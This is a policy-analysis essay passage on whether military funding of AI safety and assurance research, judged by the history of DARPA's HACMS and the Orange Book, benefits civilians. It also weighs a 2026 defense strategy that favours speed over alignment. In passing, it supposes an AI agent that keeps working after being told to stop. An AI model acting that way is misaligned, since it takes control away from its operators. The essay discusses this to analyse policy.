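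*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay et al., 2019) argues that an agency like DARPA is suited to research with a practical mission, on a young technology with much room to improve, in an area that existing companies and funders serve badly. Formal verification fitted that description in 2012. Solvers were improving quickly and two large proofs existed, but few customers were asking for more. The assurance of learned systems fits less well. The field is young, but nobody knows how much proofs about large networks can improve. Commercial AI also moves fast enough to overtake a public program, as ARIA found when it cancelled part of its work on guaranteed safe AI.

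### Conditions for wide benefit

The economic studies and the history of HACMS suggest four conditions under which defense research on safety is likely to help other people:

- soldiers and civilians face the same threat;
- the results are unclassified and open for others to use;
- a scientific base already exists;
- both groups want the property that the research aims to guarantee.

HACMS helped to suggest these conditions, so its meeting them is no evidence that they are right. The Orange Book is a slightly better check, although two cases are still very few. Its tools were immature and under export control, and it aimed at a kind of secrecy that banks did not need. The Orange Book met few of the conditions and produced little that civilians used.

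HACMS addressed a threat that civilians also faced. Fisher and colleagues describe how Jerome Radcliff showed in 2011 that he could hack his own insulin pump by radio and make it deliver the wrong dose. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep's transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

Military and civilian users also share some threats to AI systems. A network that misreads a camera image endangers a delivery van as well as an army truck. Other civilian worries, such as a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager's delusions, are very different from the problems a military buyer would pay to prevent. A weapon that works exactly as its owner intends may still endanger civilians near a battlefield.

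HACMS had a mixed but good record on openness. By the end of the program, the quadcopter's code and seL4 were open to anyone, but Boeing's helicopter remained restricted and companies had to buy a license to use CompCert commercially. DARPA's AI programs have partly continued the practice of releasing work openly, since GARD released its testing tools and CLARA asks for open-source software.

Attack results are harder to share. If a red team finds a paint pattern that hides a truck from a drone's vision system, publishing it helps civilian engineers but also helps an enemy hide trucks. Programmers can usually fix a memory bug before they disclose it, but retraining a network may not remove its weakness. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, places some initiatives in classified annexes. It is unclear how typical such secrecy is. Fieldhouse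 and Mertens describe military research as often classified, while Howell and colleagues say the vast majority of defense research is not.

The two cases differ most clearly in their scientific base. Researchers on earlier verification projects had to invent their tools while using them. By 2012, according to Fisher and colleagues, many robust tools were publicly available, and people other than their inventors could use them productively. No verifier can handle large neural networks, and most of what people want from them has no specification to verify against. Isolation and run-time monitors have a much stronger base, because they rely on proofs about ordinary software and on well-understood physics.

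The last condition held for most of what HACMS proved. Memory safety prevents the same kinds of errors in a pacemaker as in a helicopter. Military and civilian users of AI both want a system that resists tampering and recognizes a pedestrian, but they may disagree about whether it should ever refuse an order. A hospital might want an AI system to refuse a doctor's request for a lethal dose, while an army might regard any refusal of a lawful order as a defect.

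### Why military demand might help

Armed forces have a strong reason to want AI that works. A drone that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one can kill people on its own side, and an enemy will look for inputs that cause such mistakes. Few civilian customers lose as much when a product fails, so one might expect the military to pay for assurance that others consider too expensive.

But this reason applies only to failures that hurt the buyer. If a targeting system wrongly identifies a family's car as a military vehicle, most of the harm falls on people who have no say in the purchase. Law, public opinion and professional ethics also give commanders reasons to care about such errors, but less directly than the loss of their own troops does. Buyers can also fail to pay for reducing a risk they know is serious, as happened in the Orange Book years.

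Another argument for defense research is how much money the Defense Department can spend. Howell and colleagues describe the department as the world's largest single investor in research and development, with about 60% of the federal total. The department may also buy the resulting products, and the prospect of a purchase much larger than the research contract encourages companies to invest their own money. A civilian science agency that pays for a proof about a drone can't also offer to buy the drones in large numbers.

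A large budget does not guarantee long-term funding, however. The Air Force's Multics project collapsed within a few years, and DARPA usually funds an idea for three to five years. The Department of War wants monthly progress reports from its leading AI projects and first demonstrations within six months. Assuring large models still requires new methods, and a schedule like that is better suited to adapting existing ones. The military has funded some fields for decades, but the history of verified software gives little reason to assume that it will do the same for AI assurance.

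Military sponsors are also used to testing systems against a determined opponent, as DARPA did in HACMS and plans to do in SABER. Such tests can reveal failures that ordinary benchmarks miss.

Commercial AI companies also face real attackers every day. The military's advantage in testing is greatest for physical systems such as drones and trucks, where a realistic test needs a range, vehicles and people who know how an enemy would behave. For a chatbot, millions of users may find more weaknesses than a military red team could. In both cases, civilians benefit only if the testers can publish what they learn.

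### Why it might not

The first objection is that military buyers may value speed more than assurance. The Department of War's strategy, which Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in these areas as "operational risks".

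Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts AI, not by whether the AI is reliable or performs well. This is slightly too strong, because the department's AI strategy also calls for measuring how much AI contributes to missions. But the article is right about reliability, since the strategy calls for measures of speed, usage, mission impact and the objectivity of models' answers, but none of how often systems fail.

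Hegseth has reason to worry about slow procurement. If an opponent fields better systems first, soldiers may die because their own side was still testing, and some tests cause delay without finding much. But whether delay is worse than deploying a flawed system depends on how flawed the system is, and a commander can only guess at that without testing.

The 30-day target would also favor some safety methods over others. A proof about one network is of little use if another network replaces it a month later, and few verifiers could finish in that time. Isolation and run-time monitors can stay in place when the model changes. The strategy may help with these, because it requires modular designs with documented interfaces so that outside companies can replace parts without the main contractor's help. Engineers could put a monitor at the same interfaces. Parts of the department still want stronger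 evidence. Forrest Shull presented the Pentagon's draft plan for formal methods four months after Hegseth's strategy appeared.

A deeper objection is that military funders may pay for AI that follows orders reliably but not for AI that can recognize an order it should refuse. The HACMS teams assumed that an authorized user may order anything, and the Department of War takes a similar view of AI models. It wants models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications and has ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services. If a company's terms forbade its model to help select targets, for instance, the department would want that restriction removed wherever the law allows the use.

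Defenders can reply that obedience is a safety property. An AI agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop is dangerous in a hospital as well as in an army. Most people would also be uneasy about an armed machine that chose which orders to accept. Research on keeping AI under the control of its authorized operators could therefore help anyone worried about losing control of it.

That reply works for an order to stop, which is rarely harmful, but it is less convincing for an order to attack. Human soldiers can refuse a plainly illegal order, and a commander who plans to give one has to take that into account. A machine that checks only the sender's credentials removes this obstacle. The word "lawful" in a contract binds the system's users, but it does not enable the system to tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. The more reliably such machines obey, the more the public depends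 on the character of their commanders and on the courts that might restrain those commanders.

Finally, a military may use better safety methods to deploy more AI sooner. Suppose a type of drone flies 10,000 hours a year and has a dangerous failure once every 1,000 hours, or about ten times a year. A new method cuts the rate to once every 4,000 hours. Commanders now trust the drone and fly it 60,000 hours a year, so failures rise to 15 and do more total harm, even though each flight is safer.

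More failures need not mean more harm overall, because the extra flights might replace missions that use a less accurate weapon, or rescue people whom nobody could otherwise reach. Civilians who adopt the same method get the full reduction in risk unless they also expand their use, as could happen with delivery drones.

The value of the research depends largely on whether doubts about reliability are holding back deployment. If they are, a better method speeds up deployment, and the extra use may cancel out the gain. Hegseth's strategy suggests that such doubts now matter less, because the department plans to deploy new models quickly even if their alignment is imperfect. In that case, a better method would mostly prevent failures in systems that would be deployed anyway, which makes the research more valuable. But a buyer willing to deploy without evidence of safety also has less reason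 to pay for that evidence.
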